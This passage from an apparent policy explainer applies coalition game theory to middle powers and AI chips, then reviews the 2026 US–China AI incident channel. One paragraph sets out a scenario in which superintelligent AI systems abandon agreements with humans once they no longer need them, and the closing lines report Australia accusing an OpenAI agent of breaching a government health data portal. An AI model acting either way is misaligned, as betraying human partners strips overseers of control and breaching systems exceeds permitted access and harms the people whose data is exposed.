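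Middle powers might gain by acting as a bloc. In the example with strengths of 1, the bloc can win with either leader, and neither leader can win by recruiting only some of the bloc's members. But the middle powers' average bargaining power falls slightly, from a combined Shapley value of 0.35 when they act separately to 1/3 as a bloc. Forming the bloc mainly helps the weaker leader, whose value rises from 0.20 to 1/3, while the stronger leader's falls from 0.45 to 1/3.

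A bloc also cannot stop the two leaders from combining against it. Middle powers would have more protection if they controlled something that both leaders needed and neither could seize or replace, such as a specialized part of the chip supply. Cooperating with them would then create value that the leaders could not get by excluding them.

*The polarity problem draft* raises a similar possibility for humanity in a world with several superintelligent AI systems. Even if most of these systems did not share human goals, people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. But if the stronger members no longer needed human help after defeating their rivals, they might have no reason to honor their agreement with people.

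### The US–China dialogue and other countries

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced regular talks with China on advanced AI and a separate channel for communicating about serious incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

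On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Bessent had said the new dialogue was in place (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said it was meant to protect both states and prevent misunderstandings between them, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Two states that warn each other about accidents are not a blocking coalition, because they do not gain at anyone else's expense, and fewer accidents would benefit other countries too. Bessent has also said that the two governments want to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. That goal excludes some actors, but many other governments may support it. The situation would be closer to the majority game if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit which other states could develop advanced AI and kept the benefits for themselves. The announced plans do not go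 that far, and experts who spoke to VOA expect a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry has called its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance, while arguing for a central role for the United Nations. How other countries would take part is unsettled. VOA reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Australia would not necessarily learn of such an incident through a channel between Washington and Beijing.
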